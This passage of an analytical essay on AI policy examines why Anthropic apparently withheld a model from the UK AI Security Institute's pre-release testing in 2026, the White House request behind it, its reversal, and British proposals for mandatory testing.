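It's also possible that the White House began asking only after AISI had tested Astra, and that the official made a new policy sound older than it was. Or the White House may have pressed Anthropic harder than OpenAI.

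The official's "every" can only cover a short period, because President Trump's voluntary scheme for early US access dates only from June 2026. In late August it was still unclear whether any lab had begun to take part. The official was probably describing what the White House had wanted since June as if the labs had always done it.

If the policy covered Astra, the request was less of an obstacle than it sounded, because OpenAI satisfied both governments before launch. It would then be harder to blame the policy alone for what happened to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic could have allowed time for a British test after the American one, unless US officials took longer over its model or asked for more.

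### Why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the model came out, and a request made after 1 September can't have caused the original decision. According to Minval Politika, some Whitehall officials suspected early on that Anthropic had acted at the administration's request, but they had no confirmation.

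The best evidence for American influence is Anthropic's announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". A company free to choose its foreign partners would not have needed to coordinate with the government. This doesn't prove that officials told Anthropic to leave out AISI. After June, Anthropic could easily have decided on its own to keep a powerful hacking model inside the country.

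Another possible reason is that Anthropic and AISI had both paused some of their cyber tests after that summer's incidents, so there may have been little hacking work that either was ready to do on 1 September.

But this can't explain why AISI got nothing at all. Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology as well as cybersecurity, and a pause in cyber tests was no reason to stop AISI from testing the model's biological knowledge or safeguards. AISI tested Astra in simulations during its own suspension. And when Anthropic explained the situation to AISI, it gave a geographic reason. If Anthropic had been worried about unsafe testing, it could easily have said so, since AISI had already published an account of its own mistakes.

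British officials also feared what the Financial Times called a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. One government source worried that AISI would stop getting the newest models altogether. The worry predated Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent review of the risk of losing access to advanced models.

It isn't clear how a lab would benefit from protectionism against AISI, which doesn't sell anything or compete with anyone. OpenAI gave AISI its best model in the same week that Anthropic held back. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, so Anthropic was still willing to let foreign governments use its previous model. If the protectionism came from Washington instead, it is hardly a separate explanation from Washington's request to let Americans go first, because protectionism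 would take the form of such a request.

The most likely explanation is therefore that Anthropic was trying to stay on good terms with the US government, whether or not officials had made a specific request by 1 September. The pause in cyber tests may have made the decision easier.

### What the labs stood to gain in September

The comparison works only if the benefits of cooperating with Britain didn't fall at the same time. AISI could offer a little less than usual because its most dangerous tests were on hold until October, but its staff and knowledge of safeguards hadn't changed.

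The political benefits of voluntary testing had grown. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, MPs summoned Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing. They planned to examine whether the law should require independent testing before release, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. A lab hoping to avoid such a law would have wanted to show Parliament that voluntary testing was working.

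Withholding a model also brought bad publicity. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but he didn't criticize Anthropic in the reply that LBC reported.

This was therefore a bad time for Anthropic to disappoint the British. If it had cared most about regulatory goodwill or its reputation in Britain, it should have been especially keen to share Mythos 5.1. Something else mattered more to it, most likely the US government's wishes.

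### Why compliance doesn't show that the gains were small

Anthropic readily gave up one of AISI's tests when Washington asked it to, but the tests may still have been valuable to the company.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a British test of one model is worth $5 million to a lab and that another export ban would cost it $500 million. If defying the White House makes a ban 2 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of defiance is $10 million, twice what the test is worth, so the lab should comply. An observer can infer from its compliance only that the test was worth less to the lab than the trouble it avoided. After June, Anthropic had reason to think that trouble could be enormous.

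The US government can also offer labs rewards that AISI can't match. RUSI points out that giving Washington early access may help a lab win government contracts and stay ahead of competitors.

Complying also hurt the labs less than it might seem, because the White House reportedly asked them only to delay AISI's access. AISI could still test the model later. A lab that waited would lose the chance to fix safeguards before the first customers used the model, which is when AISI's advice has been most useful, but it would keep its relationship with AISI and could use the findings for its next model.

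Outsiders also have very little compliance to observe. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had kept from AISI, but neither Anthropic nor AISI has confirmed that. No public record shows OpenAI withholding anything. It canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders never saw whether it would have kept that model from the British.

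The visible evidence is therefore limited to one model that Anthropic held back, and the US government may not have asked it to do so. This supports the claim that a home government's wishes can outweigh the gains from cooperating abroad, but it doesn't show how large those gains were or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice.

It would have been much more informative if a lab had kept sharing models against the White House's wishes, because that would have shown the lab thought cooperation with Britain was worth a real risk. OpenAI did this with Astra if it had received the request before AISI tested the model and US officials hadn't finished their review at the time. Without the dates, OpenAI could equally have shared Astra when it had no reason not to.

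### How the request ended

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* adds that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters. The next day, Narayan said that Britain would keep its early access and that AISI was already testing Gemini 4 Argon.

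The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Stan reported that he credited close work with the Americans and a recent summit hosted by King Charles, where ministers had met technology executives. As a minister, Narayan had an interest in crediting diplomacy. The administration may also have changed its mind for its own reasons, since its new AI task force had announced, two days before the Telegraph's report, that developers must report security incidents.

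Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it also lobbied the White House to let it work with AISI again. If either did, that would be some of the best evidence that it wanted AISI's tests for their own sake.

It is also unclear exactly what the White House gave up. It may have stopped asking to test models first, or it may have kept testing first and promised to be quick. AISI could test a model before its release in both cases, but in the second, a slow American review could still prevent that.

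Argon is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google may never have received the request and may have been sharing the model all along.

On 13 October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would act on a warning from AISI or the British intelligence agencies. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would look into a warning immediately and could halt a model's training or release if it controlled the model. Lord Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if it saw convincing evidence that the model was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. But AISI could hardly have warned Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 before its release without access to the model.

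### November and December

OpenAI's cooperation appeared unchanged after the episode, since the company let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. AISI plans further tests on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

No public record shows that Anthropic has given AISI a model before release since the reversal. If American pressure was the only obstacle, Anthropic should give AISI its next powerful model before release.

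The next chance may not come soon. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier. Burnham's office didn't say whether they had discussed access.

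### Washington's consent

AISI had always needed a lab's permission to test its models, and the events of 2026 made clear that it also needed the US government not to object. Both the June order and the September request concerned models that could be used for hacking. Labs are likely to build more of these models, so the issue will probably return.

Narayan seemed to understand this, since he had warned in October that access to another country's technology might not be permanent. He also planned to argue in his speech on 12 October that Britain should develop more technology of its own to gain a greater say over how AI is used.

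American and British policy could easily diverge again. Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027 that independent experts should check how developers manage AI's risks. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

British politicians have suggested relying on law instead of the labs' goodwill. In November, the Commons business committee called for an AI bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or ban a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency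 a condition of operating in the country.

A law like that would work better on a lab that was reluctant to share a model than on one that wanted to share it but had orders from Washington not to. The second lab would have to break American law, stay out of the British market or persuade the White House to change its mind. Britain is one of OpenAI's biggest markets, so the company would have good reason to try persuasion first.
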